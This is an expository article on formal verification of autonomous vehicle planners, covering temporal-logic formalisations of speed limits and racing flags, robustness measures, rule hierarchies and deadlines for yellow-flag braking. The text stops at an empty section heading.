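# Formal verification of autonomous vehicle planners against speed limits and race rules

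## What is verified, and what a proof says

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a stated requirement in every situation that a model of the system allows. For an autonomous vehicle, the system is often the planner, the software that chooses the car's manoeuvre, path and speed from what its sensors report. The requirement may be a traffic rule, such as a speed limit, or a race rule, such as the duty to slow down under a yellow flag. Engineers also test planners on tracks and in simulators, but Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, judged testing and simulation alone insufficient to ensure that autonomous robots behave correctly. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, describe verification in general as the process of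 establishing justified confidence in such machines.

Driverless racing is a convenient setting for studying the problem because a race has few rules compared with a highway code, and the teams know the track in advance. Betz, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous Vehicles on the Edge*, describe a racetrack as a single drivable lane between an inner and an outer bound, with run-off areas and walls beyond. Officials send signals by radio, so the software does not have to recognise flags in camera images. The cars exceed 170 mph (76 metres per second), which leaves little time to recover from a wrong decision.

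Three racing series supply the settings. In the Indy Autonomous Challenge, first raced in 2021, university teams write the software for identical full-size race cars. Roborace, a competition for driverless electric cars, ran from 2015 to 2022. The Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League has raced modified Super Formula single-seaters since 2024. Al Zaabi (2026), in *Abu Dhabi’s driverless racing league set for Saturday’s international debut*, previewed its first multi-car race away from its home circuit, at Imola in Italy. The Indy cars ran at Laguna Seca in California two days before that race, according to Fox News' *Driverless racing goes global. Will fans care?* (2026). Results from the track apply only partly to the road. Gan and Labi (2026), in *High-Speed Driverless Racing*, point out that race cars carry no passengers and run on closed, well-defined courses, while road cars must handle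 complex traffic and keep their occupants comfortable.

### The path of a speed command

Suppose a car is lapping an oval at 170 mph when race control, the officials and radio system that send flags to the cars, signals yellow. Under the Indy Autonomous Challenge rules described in *HALO* (Harder, Kulkarni and Behl, 2025), the car must now stay below 65 mph. Several layers of software connect that signal to the brakes. The paper *er.autopilot 1.0* (Raji, Caporale and colleagues, 2023) describes these layers in the car of TII EuroRacing, a team that finished second and third in the first two events of the series.

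A transponder on the car receives the flag. The localisation software estimates the car's position and speed from satellite receivers and inertial sensors, and the perception software detects other vehicles and obstacles. The mission planner uses the flag, the car's position and the phase of the race to determine a maximum speed and what the car may do, such as overtake or enter the pit lane. The planner is a finite-state machine, which has a fixed list of modes and rules for switching between them. The team chose this form because race rules change and the code had to be easy to update.

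A behaviour planner then chooses manoeuvres such as following or overtaking. In er.autopilot, this layer is not a separate program. The mission planner permits or forbids overtaking, and when overtaking is forbidden, the trajectory planner, which the team calls the local planner, keeps a set distance from the car ahead. The trajectory planner runs 50 times a second. It generates candidate trajectories around a racing line that the team computed beforehand and picks the one with the lowest cost. Each trajectory is a sequence of positions, with a speed and a time for each position.

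The last component is the controller, which runs 100 times a second and turns the chosen trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. At high speed it balances several aims, using a formula that penalizes departures from the planned speed but does not forbid them. Proving that the planner never plans a speed above the limit therefore does not prove that the car will stay within it.

The University of Virginia car that Harder and colleagues describe sets its speed more directly. A lookup table gives a target speed for each flag and each zone of the track, and two feedback controllers, one for the accelerator and one for the brake, bring the car to that speed. Cars on public roads use much the same layers, but they get the limit from a stored map or a camera that reads signs.

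A speed limit looks like the easiest traffic rule to prove that a car obeys. It only requires the car's speed *v* to stay at or below the limit *v*<sub>max</sub> (*v* ≤ *v*<sub>max</sub>), whereas a safe following distance depends on what another driver does next.

Verifying that a planner obeys the speed limit is complicated because the limit changes with the flag and the car's location. Under a yellow flag, the Indy cars may do 65 mph on the track but only 35 mph in the pit lane. The planner also has to learn which limit applies, and that information can arrive late. On a track with poor radio coverage, a car may receive nothing from race control for several seconds in every lap. Harder and colleagues set their software to stop the car after 25 seconds without flag data. At 40 metres per second, which they give as a typical racing speed, the car covers a kilometre in that time.

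The third complication is that a car cannot slow down instantly. At a steady deceleration of 10 m/s², roughly the strength of gravity, slowing from 170 to 65 mph (76 to 29 m/s) takes 4.7 seconds and (76² − 29²) / (2 × 10), or nearly 250 metres. If the rule "under a yellow flag the speed is never above 65 mph" is read literally, every car at racing speed breaks it the moment the flag appears, however good its software.

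### Model, requirement and assumption

Every result in formal verification has the form *under assumptions A, model M satisfies requirement R*. The proof applies to the model, which is a mathematical description of the software, the car and its surroundings. The requirement is the rule, stated precisely enough that every possible run of the model either satisfies or violates it. The assumptions are conditions accepted without proof, such as a minimum braking power or a correctly received flag.

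A toy speed controller, for example, runs 100 times a second. In the model, the car can gain at most 10 m/s of speed per second, so at most 0.1 m/s between runs. The controller opens the throttle only if the speed is at least 0.1 m/s below the limit, and otherwise keeps it closed. The requirement is that the speed never exceeds the limit. The assumptions are that the car starts at or below the limit, the limit stays constant, the speed measurement is exact, the controller always runs on time, and the car gains no speed with the throttle closed.

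The proof has two cases. If the speed is at least 0.1 m/s below the limit, the car can gain at most 0.1 m/s before the next run, so it stays at or below the limit. If the speed is closer to the limit than that, the throttle is closed and the car gains no speed. Each step that starts at or below the limit therefore also ends at or below it. The first step starts at or below the limit, so the requirement holds for a drive of any length.

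The argument used only an upper bound on the acceleration, so it covers every car and every throttle setting within that bound. Larger proofs generalize in the same way. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on a safety model for self-driving cars, proves collision avoidance for all possible implementations within a "control envelope", the range of actions that the model permits.

If an assumption fails, the proof remains correct but no longer describes the real car, which may then exceed the speed limit. For example, a car on a steep descent can gain speed with the throttle closed. If the speed sensor reads 1 m/s too low, the car may exceed the limit by 1 m/s while the controller works as designed. A problem that is harder to notice arises when assumptions contradict one another. No run can then satisfy them all, so any requirement can be proved, even an absurd one. In a full vehicle,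 many assumptions about one layer are claims about another. The planner's proof, for instance, assumes that the perception software delivers what it should, and engineers can write such dependencies down as contracts between components.

### Proof, testing and monitoring

Testing runs the real car, and simulation runs its software against a computer model of the car and track. Both examine one run at a time, so they are more likely to miss dangerous runs when those runs are rare.

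One part of the HALO software sends a new target speed only when the flag changes colour, because a constant stream of speed commands would override the other safety functions. A much simpler planner might use the same logic with no other safeguard. If the one message with the yellow-flag speed were lost between two programs on that car, nothing would repeat it, and the car would stay at its green-flag speed. If this happened in one run out of ten million, the probability of never seeing it in a million independent test runs would be (1 − 10⁻⁷)<sup>1,000,000</sup>, or about 90 per cent.

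Model checking automatically examines every state that a model can reach. It finds the fault at once here, since three flags and three target speeds give only nine states. At each flag change the message may arrive or be lost, and the checker follows both branches regardless of their probability. In one run, the car starts at the green-flag speed under a green flag, the flag turns yellow, the message is lost, and the target stays at the green-flag speed. This run is a counterexample, meaning a run that breaks the requirement, and an engineer can replay it step by step.

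The engineer can make the proof succeed by assuming that no message is ever lost, but somebody then has to justify that assumption. Alternatively, the planner can repeat its message, which is better engineering but still requires the assumption that at least one repeat arrives in time.

A runtime monitor is a program that checks requirements while the car drives. In the example, it would compare the flag with the target speed and slow the car when the two disagree. It needs no estimate of how often messages go missing, and it works on the actual car. But it reacts only once the mismatch exists, provides no evidence about runs that have not happened, and can itself fail. Harder and colleagues, whose HALO system is a set of such monitors, list the assumption that all of them are working as one of the system's limitations.

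Faults of this sort also occur in real vehicles, not just toy examples. Alice, a driverless vehicle from Caltech, competed in the qualifying event of the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a US government contest for autonomous cars in city traffic. In a task that involved left turns into traffic, it nearly caused a collision and then got stuck, stuttering in the middle of an intersection. Wongpiromsarn, Mitra and colleagues, in *Verification of Periodically Controlled Hybrid Systems*, trace the fault to an interaction between the planner, the controller and the obstacle-avoidance software. The planner commanded a sharp left turn from low speed, but the controller limited the rate of steering at low speed to protect the mechanism, so Alice strayed from its path. The obstacle-avoidance software then slowed the vehicle, and the cycle repeated. Thousands of hours of simulation and more than 300 miles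 of field tests had not revealed the fault.

Wongpiromsarn and colleagues later proved that, in a model of Alice's planner and controller, the vehicle stays within a fixed distance of its planned path and makes progress along it, provided the path meets certain geometric conditions. Because the proof came after the failure, the case is better evidence that testing can miss faults than that a proof would have caught this one. A proof using a model without the steering limit would also have missed it.

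Proof does not replace testing. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) treats the two as complementary, because a test exercises only one control algorithm with specific parameters but does so on a real robot in a real environment, where the physics does not have to be modelled. *Slow Down, Move Over* proposes using proof to cover every situation in the model and tests to provide evidence that the model works as expected.

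### Safety, liveness and the language of time

Requirements on a planner fall into two classes. A *safety property* states that something bad never happens, for example that the car never exceeds the limit. Any violation happens at a definite moment, so a recording up to that moment is enough to prove it. A *liveness property* states that something good eventually happens, for example that a car ordered to return to the pits gets there. No finite recording can refute a liveness property, because the car might still arrive later.

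A planner needs both kinds of property, because a parked car satisfies every speed limit. Alice's stuttering was partly a failure to make progress. Harder and colleagues acknowledge the tension between the two in their own design, whose margins sometimes stop the car when it might have been safe to drive on. Adding a deadline turns a progress requirement into a safety property. For example, "the car reaches the pits within three minutes" is a safety property because a three-minute recording can show that the car violated it.

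Temporal logic is a language for stating such requirements exactly. Amir Pnueli proposed its best-known form, linear temporal logic, for the verification of programs in 1977. It has four basic operators:

- Always (symbol G): at every moment, the car's speed is at or below the limit in force.
- Eventually (F): at some moment, the car enters the pit lane.
- Next (X): at the next planning step, the target speed is the yellow-flag speed.
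- Until (U): the car stays behind its opponent until race control permits it to overtake.

The everyday words can mislead. In its standard form, "until" also requires that the permission eventually comes; a "weak" version drops that requirement, so the car may follow forever. "Next" means the next step of the model, whatever its length, which is 20 milliseconds for a planner that runs 50 times a second.

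Operators can be combined, and their order matters. "Always eventually a flag message arrives" means that messages keep arriving forever, although the gaps between them may be long. "Eventually always a flag message arrives" means that from some moment on there is a message at every step. The rule that the toy flag planner broke is G(yellow → X(target = yellow-flag speed)), which means that whenever the flag is yellow, the target speed at the next step is the yellow-flag speed. The formula constrains the target speed but not how long the car may take to slow down. Limiting that time requires a language with seconds and metres per second, which signal temporal logic adds.

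## Speed limits as formal requirements

Signal temporal logic (STL) extends linear temporal logic in two ways. Its basic statements are inequalities about measured quantities, such as a speed in metres per second, and its operators can carry time bounds. The formula F<sub>[0,5]</sub>(*v* ≤ 20) means that at some moment in the next five seconds the speed is at most 20 m/s. With G in place of F, the speed must stay at or below 20 m/s for all five seconds. Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, in *Formal Methods to Comply with Rules of the Road in Autonomous Driving*, survey the field and find that STL is the preferred logic for traffic rules. They write the maximum-speed rule as

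G<sub>[0,T]</sub>(*v*(t) < *v*<sub>max</sub>),

where T is the length of the drive under evaluation.

Formalising a speed limit requires choosing between "<" and "≤", because a car at exactly the limit breaks the rule only under "<". German law sets a "maximum permissible speed", which favours "≤". It is harder to decide what *v* and *v*<sub>max</sub> stand for, and whether any real car could satisfy "always".

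### Which speed, and where the limit begins

A car has a planned speed, a measured speed and a true speed. The law limits the true speed, but the planner only chooses the planned one. Suppose that the true speed is never more than ε above the measured speed, and that the controller never lets the measured speed rise more than δ above the plan. The true speed then stays within the limit if the planner satisfies

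G(*v*<sub>plan</sub> ≤ *v*<sub>max</sub> − δ − ε).

With a limit of 100 km/h, a controller error of 2 km/h and a sensor error of 1 km/h, the planner may plan at most 97 km/h. Both error bounds must come from tests of the controller and the sensor. Published rules tend to omit this margin. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, compares a vehicle's recorded speed directly with the limit, although it allows for measurement error when it defines a standstill.

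The limit also depends on where the car is, so *v*<sub>max</sub> should be a function of position. Maierhofer and colleagues divide the road into short lane segments and take the lowest limit of all the segments that the car's body touches. A lower limit therefore applies as soon as the front bumper passes the sign, while a higher one applies only once the rear bumper has passed it. A car that straddles two lanes with different limits must obey the lower one.

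Under this definition a car that arrives at the sign too fast breaks the rule only at the sign, although the mistake happened earlier, when it failed to brake. A planner needs a requirement that fails in time to do something about it. If the next limit *v*<sub>next</sub> begins at distance *d* and the car can comfortably slow down at *b*, the requirement is

G(*v*² ≤ *v*<sub>next</sub>² + 2*bd*).

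A car slowing from 130 to 100 km/h at a gentle 2 m/s² must start braking at least 133 metres before the sign. *Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) builds its traffic rules from similar conditions, which compare the car's braking distance with its distance to a fixed point on the map. Proofs about moving cars also use the requirement that the braking distance not exceed the remaining distance as an invariant, a condition that every step of the system preserves.

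### Late limits, hazards and brief overshoots

The braking inequality helps only if the car knows about the lower limit in advance. An electronic sign above a motorway may switch from 120 to 80 km/h just as a car passes under it. At 2 m/s², and with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the car needs 5.9 seconds to comply. A simple repair adds a grace period:

G(¬O<sub>[0,6]</sub> drop → *v* ≤ *v*<sub>max</sub>).

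The operator O ("once") looks backwards in time, so the formula means that the car must be within the limit unless the limit dropped during the last six seconds. Maierhofer and colleagues use this pattern for following distance, where a car has three seconds to restore a safe gap after another vehicle cuts in. For speed it is too lenient, because it permits anything during the six seconds, including acceleration. A better formula replaces the sudden drop with a ramp:

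G(*v* ≤ max(*v*<sub>new</sub>, *v*<sub>old</sub> − *b* · max(0, τ − *r*))).

τ is the time since the drop and *r* is the reaction time. In the example, the ceiling stays at 120 km/h for 0.3 seconds, falls to about 101 km/h after three seconds and reaches 80 km/h after 5.9 seconds. A car can always satisfy this requirement if it obeyed the old limit and its brakes can deliver *b*.

Braking to meet a speed limit can be dangerous or unlawful. Suppose a lorry hides an 80 km/h sign until a car doing 120 km/h is 50 metres away. The car must brake at 6.2 m/s² to comply by the time it reaches the sign. Another rule in the set by Maierhofer and colleagues forbids braking harder than 2 m/s² on an empty lane without good cause, and its definition of good cause does not include speed signs, so the car will break one rule or the other. If a second lorry is close behind, the harder braking may also cause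 a collision.

Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, have a general method for exceptions. They write each rule as "always, premise implies conclusion" and add the negation of every exception to the premise. For the speed limit this gives

G(¬hazard → *v* ≤ *v*<sub>max</sub>).

The difficulty is then to define "hazard". If it means "another vehicle is less than two seconds behind", the exception covers much of ordinary motorway traffic. It should mean that every way of obeying the limit leads to a collision, but a planner cannot determine this from the current scene alone, because it depends on all the trajectories open to the car.

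Brief overshoots raise a different problem. A controller that tracks 100 km/h will sometimes touch 100.5, and under the literal rule that is a violation. An engineer may tolerate a small excess δ for a short time:

G(*v* ≤ *v*<sub>max</sub> + δ) ∧ G F<sub>[0,3]</sub>(*v* ≤ *v*<sub>max</sub>).

The second half means that the car is never more than three seconds away from a moment of compliance. A car could satisfy this by driving 1 km/h too fast all day and dipping below the limit for an instant every three seconds. Writing F<sub>[0,3]</sub> G<sub>[0,10]</sub> instead of F<sub>[0,3]</sub> prevents this, because the car must then stay within the limit for ten seconds after each excess. None of these tolerances comes from the traffic code. An engineer who wants to follow the law strictly can keep the rule unchanged and lower the planned speed by the expected overshoot, as in the formula for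 sensor and controller error.

### Robustness

So far a run has either satisfied a formula or violated it. STL also assigns each run a number, its robustness, which is positive for satisfaction with room to spare and negative for violation. For the speed limit it is the smallest margin over the run:

ρ = min<sub>t</sub> (*v*<sub>max</sub> − *v*(t)).

Larger formulas follow from a few rules. "And" and "always" take the minimum of their parts, "or" and "eventually" take the maximum, and "not" changes the sign. Two short runs under a limit of 100 km/h show the calculation, with speeds and margins in km/h:

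| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, speed | 96 | 98 | 101 | 104 | 102 | 99 | 97 |
| Run A, margin | 4 | 2 | −1 | −4 | −2 | 1 | 3 |
| Run B, speed | 96 | 104 | 104 | 104 | 104 | 104 | 97 |
| Run B, margin | 4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | 3 |

Both runs have a robustness of −4 km/h because robustness measures only the worst moment. It doesn't reflect that run B spends five readings above the limit and run A only three. The overshoot formula G F<sub>[0,3]</sub>(*v* ≤ 100) distinguishes them. For each second from 0 to 3, one takes the best margin in the following three seconds, then the worst of these four values. Run A scores +1, since every excess ends in time, and run B scores −4.

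A positive robustness is a safety margin. If it is at least as large as the sensor error, the true speed also obeyed the limit. A large enough margin also rules out violations between readings. If a car's speed can change by at most 3 m/s each second and readings are one second apart, its speed between two readings can exceed the higher one by at most 1.5 m/s (5.4 km/h), so a robustness of at least 5.4 km/h is enough.

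Robustness ignores how long a violation lasts, which matters more for a planner that must choose between imperfect trajectories. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, show this with lane keeping. Once a car has left its lane to pass a broken-down vehicle, a trajectory that soon returns and one that stays outside can have the same robustness, because both have the same largest deviation. They propose a measure that adds a term for the duration of a violation. If every further second above the limit counts as much as 1 km/h, run A scores −5 and run B scores −8. The engineer chooses this weight, which determines whether the planner mainly reduces the size of violations (small weight) or their length (large weight).

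Averaging the margins would also account for duration, but it can understate a severe violation when a formula combines several rules. Halder and colleagues give the example of one rule with a score of −100 and another with +0.1. One averaging measure gives the pair a score of −50, which halves the apparent severity of the violation.

### How published formalisations state the rule

Traffic codes impose more than one duty about speed. Section 3 of the German road traffic regulation, the Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO), requires drivers to keep constant control of the vehicle, stay within the speed limit, and not obstruct traffic by driving too slowly without good reason. The StVO implements the widely ratified 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. Rizaldi and Althoff, in *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles*, summarise Article 13 of the convention as a duty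 to adapt speed to the road, the weather, speed signs and other vehicles. Maierhofer and colleagues treat compliance with such rules as mandatory for autonomous vehicles too.

They also suggest that the legal texts are so vague because courts have to be able to judge cases in which evidence is missing. An autonomous vehicle records its speed and surroundings, so its makers can work with more precise rules. In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues make rules precise in two steps. "Codification" turns the text of a rule into a logical formula, and "concretisation" defines its terms, such as "safe distance", by measurable quantities. They carried out both steps for the German overtaking rules, using a proof assistant to check the definitions, but did not cover the speed limit. Esterle and colleagues do include it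 and class the test for a violation as trivial, but they assume that the limit is already available to the car.

The version by Maierhofer and colleagues is the most detailed. They drew on the StVO, the Vienna Convention, court decisions and advice from lawyers, and wrote their rules in metric temporal logic, a relative of STL whose basic statements are true or false. Their maximum-speed rule says that a car must always respect four limits at once:

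G(*v* ≤ min(*v*<sub>sign</sub>, *v*<sub>view</sub>, *v*<sub>type</sub>, *v*<sub>brake</sub>)).

The limit *v*<sub>sign</sub> comes from the traffic signs for the lane and is infinite on stretches of German motorway without a speed limit. The limit *v*<sub>type</sub> depends on the kind of vehicle and is 80 km/h for a lorry in the paper's tests.

The limit *v*<sub>view</sub> is the highest speed from which the car can stop within the distance it can see. In simplified form, the car must satisfy *vr* + *v*²/(2*b*) ≤ *s*, where *r* is its reaction time, *b* its braking deceleration and *s* the visible distance. In fog with 50 metres of visibility, a car that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s² may drive at most about 75 km/h, even if the posted limit is higher. The original definition is stricter because it assumes the car is accelerating as hard as it can when the obstacle appears.

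The limit *v*<sub>brake</sub> ensures that the car can slow down for the next sign without abrupt braking, which the authors define as deceleration above 2 m/s² or too sudden a change in deceleration. It adds a bound on jerk to the braking inequality for an approaching sign.

Maierhofer and colleagues checked their rules against recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, mostly from drone footage of German motorways. About 78 per cent obeyed the maximum-speed rule, and about 37 per cent obeyed every rule tested. The 78 per cent figure mainly reflects compliance with signs and lorry limits, because the researchers set both *v*<sub>view</sub> and *v*<sub>brake</sub> to 180 km/h. Each recording lasts only a few seconds, so the share of drivers who comply for a whole journey is presumably lower.

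Language models can now help codify speed rules. In *TR2MTL* (2024), a language model splits a rule written in natural language into three named conditions, covering the lane, the vehicle type and the ability to brake for new restrictions. This saves an engineer some writing, but someone must still define a condition such as "keep braking speed limit", including the visible distance and braking power it depends on.

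### When rules conflict

Traffic codes can contain conflicting rules. Rizaldi and Althoff mention earlier work by Royakkers, who used deontic logic, a logic of obligations and permissions, to deal with conflicting speed limits in the Dutch traffic regulations of 1990. More often the situation creates the conflict, as when a hidden sign forces a car to either speed or brake abruptly. If a planner treats the speed limit and the rule against abrupt braking as absolute, it finds no permitted trajectory.

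A rule hierarchy settles such conflicts by ranking the rules. Mehdipour and colleagues give an example in which clearance to pedestrians outranks staying in lane, which outranks the speed limit. A rulebook is more general and leaves some pairs of rules unranked. This suits a traffic code, where nobody may have decided whether lane discipline, for example, matters more than signalling. However, the planner can then face several trajectories with no basis for choosing between them. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes a compromise by Xiao and colleagues, who sort the rules into classes and rank the classes, so that for any two rules, either one outranks the other or they rank equally.

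Hierarchies also give the vague exception for hazards a precise meaning. Mehdipour and colleagues describe a pass/fail test in which a trajectory fails if another available trajectory would have violated only lower-ranked rules. A car that exceeds the limit to avoid a collision therefore passes only if it could not have avoided the collision within the limit, even by breaking rules that rank below the limit.

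Minimum-violation planning uses the ranking while the car drives. The planner scores each candidate trajectory on every rule and compares the scores lexicographically, so a lower-ranked rule matters only when trajectories tie on every rule above it. The usual method instead adds up weighted penalties, and unless the weights are well tuned, a large enough gain in comfort or progress can outweigh a safety rule.

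Lexicographic comparison works poorly with continuous scores because exact ties almost never happen. A difference of 0.001 on a high-ranked rule makes all the rules below it irrelevant. Halder and colleagues therefore sort violations into levels. They note that exceeding a limit by 0.5 km/h is practically the same as exceeding it by 1 km/h, while exceeding it by 10 km/h is much worse. They reserve level 0 for full compliance, so even the smallest excess counts as a violation.

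Levels also let the planner combine all the scores into one number. For example, a planner might rank three rules in this order: no collision (level 0 or 1), the speed limit (0 to 3) and traffic flow (0 to 3). In binary, the first needs one digit and the others two each, so the combined score is 16 × collision + 4 × speeding + flow. When the limit drops late and a lorry is close behind, a trajectory that brakes hard and causes a collision scores 16. One that slows gently and breaks the speed limit at level 2 scores 8, so the planner chooses it. The worst possible score without a collision is 15, so speeding can never outweigh a collision. Halder and colleagues prove that this encoding always preserves the ranking of the levels.

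Their planner ranks 12 rules by priority. The speed limit comes below collision avoidance, making way for ambulances, safe distances, lane keeping and priority at intersections, but above traffic flow, comfort and the schedule. They tested the planner on 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios against the standard sequential method, which optimises one rule at a time and holds each result fixed while optimising the next. The new planner took 0.38 seconds on average, compared with 4.9 seconds for the sequential method, which found no solution in 51.3 per cent of the scenarios. Where both succeeded, the trajectories were nearly equal in quality.

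The speed-up is large, but the comparison somewhat favours the new method. Both methods search by random sampling, and the sequential one must discard every sample that falls short of an earlier result, which may explain many of its failures. The average of 0.38 seconds, measured on a workstation processor, is also longer than the 0.2 seconds between planning steps. The new method guarantees no single plan, because the planner may miss the least bad trajectory with a finite number of samples, and because it predicts that other vehicles will hold their present speed. Halder and colleagues intend it for when an ordinary planner finds no trajectory that satisfies every rule. They recommend that a safety operator or a verification program approve each deliberate violation, and that without approval the car carry out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

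### Keeping up with faster traffic

Engineers disagree about where the speed limit belongs in the ranking of rules, and in particular whether an automated car may exceed it to match surrounding traffic. Mehdipour and colleagues find no consensus on to what extent automated cars should follow such prioritised rules.

The case for matching the speed of traffic is that differences in speed can cause accidents. If most vehicles on a road with a 100 km/h limit do 125, a car doing 100 forces them to brake or change lane, and each manoeuvre could lead to an accident. The duty not to obstruct traffic also seems to support matching its speed. Esterle and colleagues cite a definition by DeCastro and colleagues that says a car impedes traffic if it falls more than a set amount below the average speed of its neighbours. With a threshold of 15 km/h, the car in this example would have to do at least 110,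 so no speed would satisfy both this rule and the limit.

The legal argument is weak, because the StVO forbids slow driving only "without good reason", and a speed limit looks like a good reason. Maierhofer and colleagues remove the contradiction by measuring slowness against the car's own permitted maximum. Under their rule, a car with a free lane ahead must not be more than 54 km/h below that maximum, so on a road with a 100 km/h limit, any speed from just above 46 to 100 km/h satisfies both rules. Almost all the vehicles in their recordings met this flow rule, and more than three quarters kept to the maximum-speed rule, which is evidence against the idea that traffic speeds uniformly.

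Maierhofer and colleagues also argue that strict compliance need not disturb traffic, because automated vehicles react faster than people. Faster reactions let a car follow safely at a shorter distance, which helps in dense traffic, but they do little for a car whose neighbours are all driving 25 km/h faster. The safety argument for matching speeds therefore still applies on roads where speeding is the norm. The argument against matching speeds is that the braking distance is 56 per cent longer at 125 km/h than at 100 km/h.

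Liability gives manufacturers a strong reason to keep their cars within the speed limit. Rizaldi and Althoff want to prove that a car always obeyed the traffic rules, so that nobody can hold it responsible for a collision. A manufacturer that designs a car to speed loses that defence. The exemption they take from the Vienna Convention applies to priority vehicles, not to cars in fast traffic.

Allowing the planner to match traffic would also change the property to be proved. The rule G(*v* ≤ max(*v*<sub>max</sub>, *v*<sub>traffic</sub>)) has no fixed ceiling, so speeding drivers would determine the limit, and the planner would depend on an accurate estimate of their average speed. An engineer could add a ceiling of, say, 10 km/h above the posted limit, and a planner can provably stay within it, but that number would be the engineer's choice rather than a legal requirement.

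## Race flags as formal requirements

A car with a map can brake before it reaches a speed sign, but it can't predict a race flag, which comes by radio and takes effect at once, wherever the car is. A flag can also change what the car may do, and it may fail to arrive. *Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge* (Hoffmann, Sagmeister et al., 2026) describes how the Technical University of Munich's car, which won the first Abu Dhabi race in 2024, processes flags. A state machine turns each flag into commands for the rest of the software, such as a speed limit, an order to enter the pits or permission to overtake. The car must always react to race control, while the team may intervene only during testing.

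### What each flag requires

Harder and colleagues list the flags of the Indy Autonomous Challenge, but their list does not quite match the official rules. The Challenge issued one rule set for its time trial at Indianapolis, where cars run alone, and another, *Autonomous Challenge @ CES*, for the January 2022 overtaking contest in Las Vegas, where an "attacker" tries to pass a "defender".

| Flag | Harder and colleagues | Indianapolis rules | Las Vegas rules |
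|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Stop immediately | Stop at a designated place | Officials may use it to reorder the cars |
| Yellow | Below 65 mph on the track, below 35 mph in the pit lane | 75 mph | 60 to 80 mph in the contest, 80 mph in the time trial |
| Black | Return to the pits | Return to the pits, with no speed limit before the pit lane | No speed limit before the pit lane |
| Purple | Engine off | An emergency flag | – |
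| Waving green | The attacker may overtake | – | Both cars receive it, and the attacker may pass in the passing zone |
| Waving blue | Marks the defender | – | A separate "defender" signal instead |

Neither official document contains the figures of 65 and 35 mph. Harder and colleagues collected their data at the same two tracks, so their numbers may come from another version of the rules or from practice sessions. Both official documents set a pit lane limit of 60 mph, falling to 30 mph beside the active pit boxes. A planner proven to stay within 35 mph in the pit lane could therefore still break the 30 mph limit.

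It is therefore better to prove that the planner obeys whatever limits are listed in a table, and to check the table against the rules before each event. The Munich software suits this approach because a separate layer translates each competition's specifics and leaves the core software unchanged.

Some flag rules cannot be expressed as speed limits. In both official documents, a yellow flag also requires a waiting car to leave its pit box, so a formula with only a speed cap would let the car stay there forever. Other rules require the planner to keep track of earlier events, because the latest flag alone does not determine what the car may do. Under the Indianapolis rules, a team that dislikes its car's behaviour at high speed can request a "meatball" flag, which cuts the car's top speed by at least 15 per cent for the rest of the run, whatever flags follow. A car that has made a safety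 stop on the track needs a red flag followed by a green one before it may continue.

### A deadline for the yellow flag

Any car at racing speed breaks the literal rule G(yellow → *v* ≤ 65 mph) as soon as the flag appears, so the only planner that provably obeys it never exceeds 65 mph at all, which is useless for racing. A workable rule sets a deadline. If *v* is the car's speed when the flag arrives, *d* the delay before it starts to brake and *b* its braking rate, the deadline is

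D = *d* + (*v* − *v*<sub>lim</sub>)/*b*.

The number *d* covers every software and hardware delay between the flag's arrival and the start of braking. For a car doing 170 mph (76 m/s) under a limit of 65 mph (29 m/s), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and a braking rate of 10 m/s², the deadline is 0.5 + 47/10, or about 5.2 seconds. The car covers about 285 metres in that time. The official limits of 75 and 80 mph shorten the deadline slightly, to 4.7 and 4.5 seconds. The formula assumes that the car does not speed up during the delay. If it is still accelerating at 3 m/s², it gains 1.5 m/s and needs 0.15 seconds more to slow down.

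The full rule must also specify when the duty ends. In STL it reads

G(↑yellow → F<sub>[0,D]</sub>((*v* ≤ *v*<sub>lim</sub>) W ¬yellow)).

The symbol ↑yellow marks the moment when the flag turns yellow, and W is the weak "until". From D seconds after that moment, the car must stay within the limit for as long as the flag remains yellow. If race control withdraws the flag after three seconds, the requirement no longer applies, even if the car is still travelling at 50 m/s.

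Basic STL cannot recall how fast the car was going when the flag appeared. An engineer can use the deadline for the car's top speed in every case, but this is too generous to slower cars. A car doing 80 mph needs only 1.2 seconds to comply, and a fixed deadline of 5.2 seconds would let it carry on for another four seconds or even accelerate. The alternative is to store the speed at the flag's arrival, *v*<sub>0</sub>, and reuse the ramp from the example of the motorway sign:

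G(yellow → *v* ≤ max(*v*<sub>lim</sub>, *v*<sub>0</sub> − *b* · max(0, τ − *d*))),

where τ is the time since the flag turned yellow. The ramp meets the limit exactly at the deadline D, and the car has to brake all the way down. If *v*<sub>0</sub> is the speed on arrival, the rule also forbids acceleration during the delay, so a car that was accelerating needs the small allowance calculated above.

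The car must be able to brake at rate *b* wherever it is when the flag appears. In a corner, the tyres already use part of their grip to turn. *Mission Performance* (Lambertini, Pini and colleagues, 2026) models this with a friction ellipse for the car of Unimore, an Italian university team. With an exponent of 2 in the formula, a car using 80 per cent of its sideways grip has √(1 − 0.8²), or 60 per cent, of its braking left. The braking rate then falls from 10 to 6 m/s², and the deadline grows to 8.3 seconds.

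Cold tyres reduce grip too. In the first Abu Dhabi final in April 2024, the leading car locked its wheels and spun on tyres that had cooled during slow laps behind a safety car, according to Motor Sport's *A2RL*. A yellow flag slows the cars, which cools their tyres, so if a second yellow flag comes soon after a restart, they may be less able to brake than they were at the first. A value of *b* measured on warm tyres would make the rule impossible to satisfy in this situation.

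### Several flags at once

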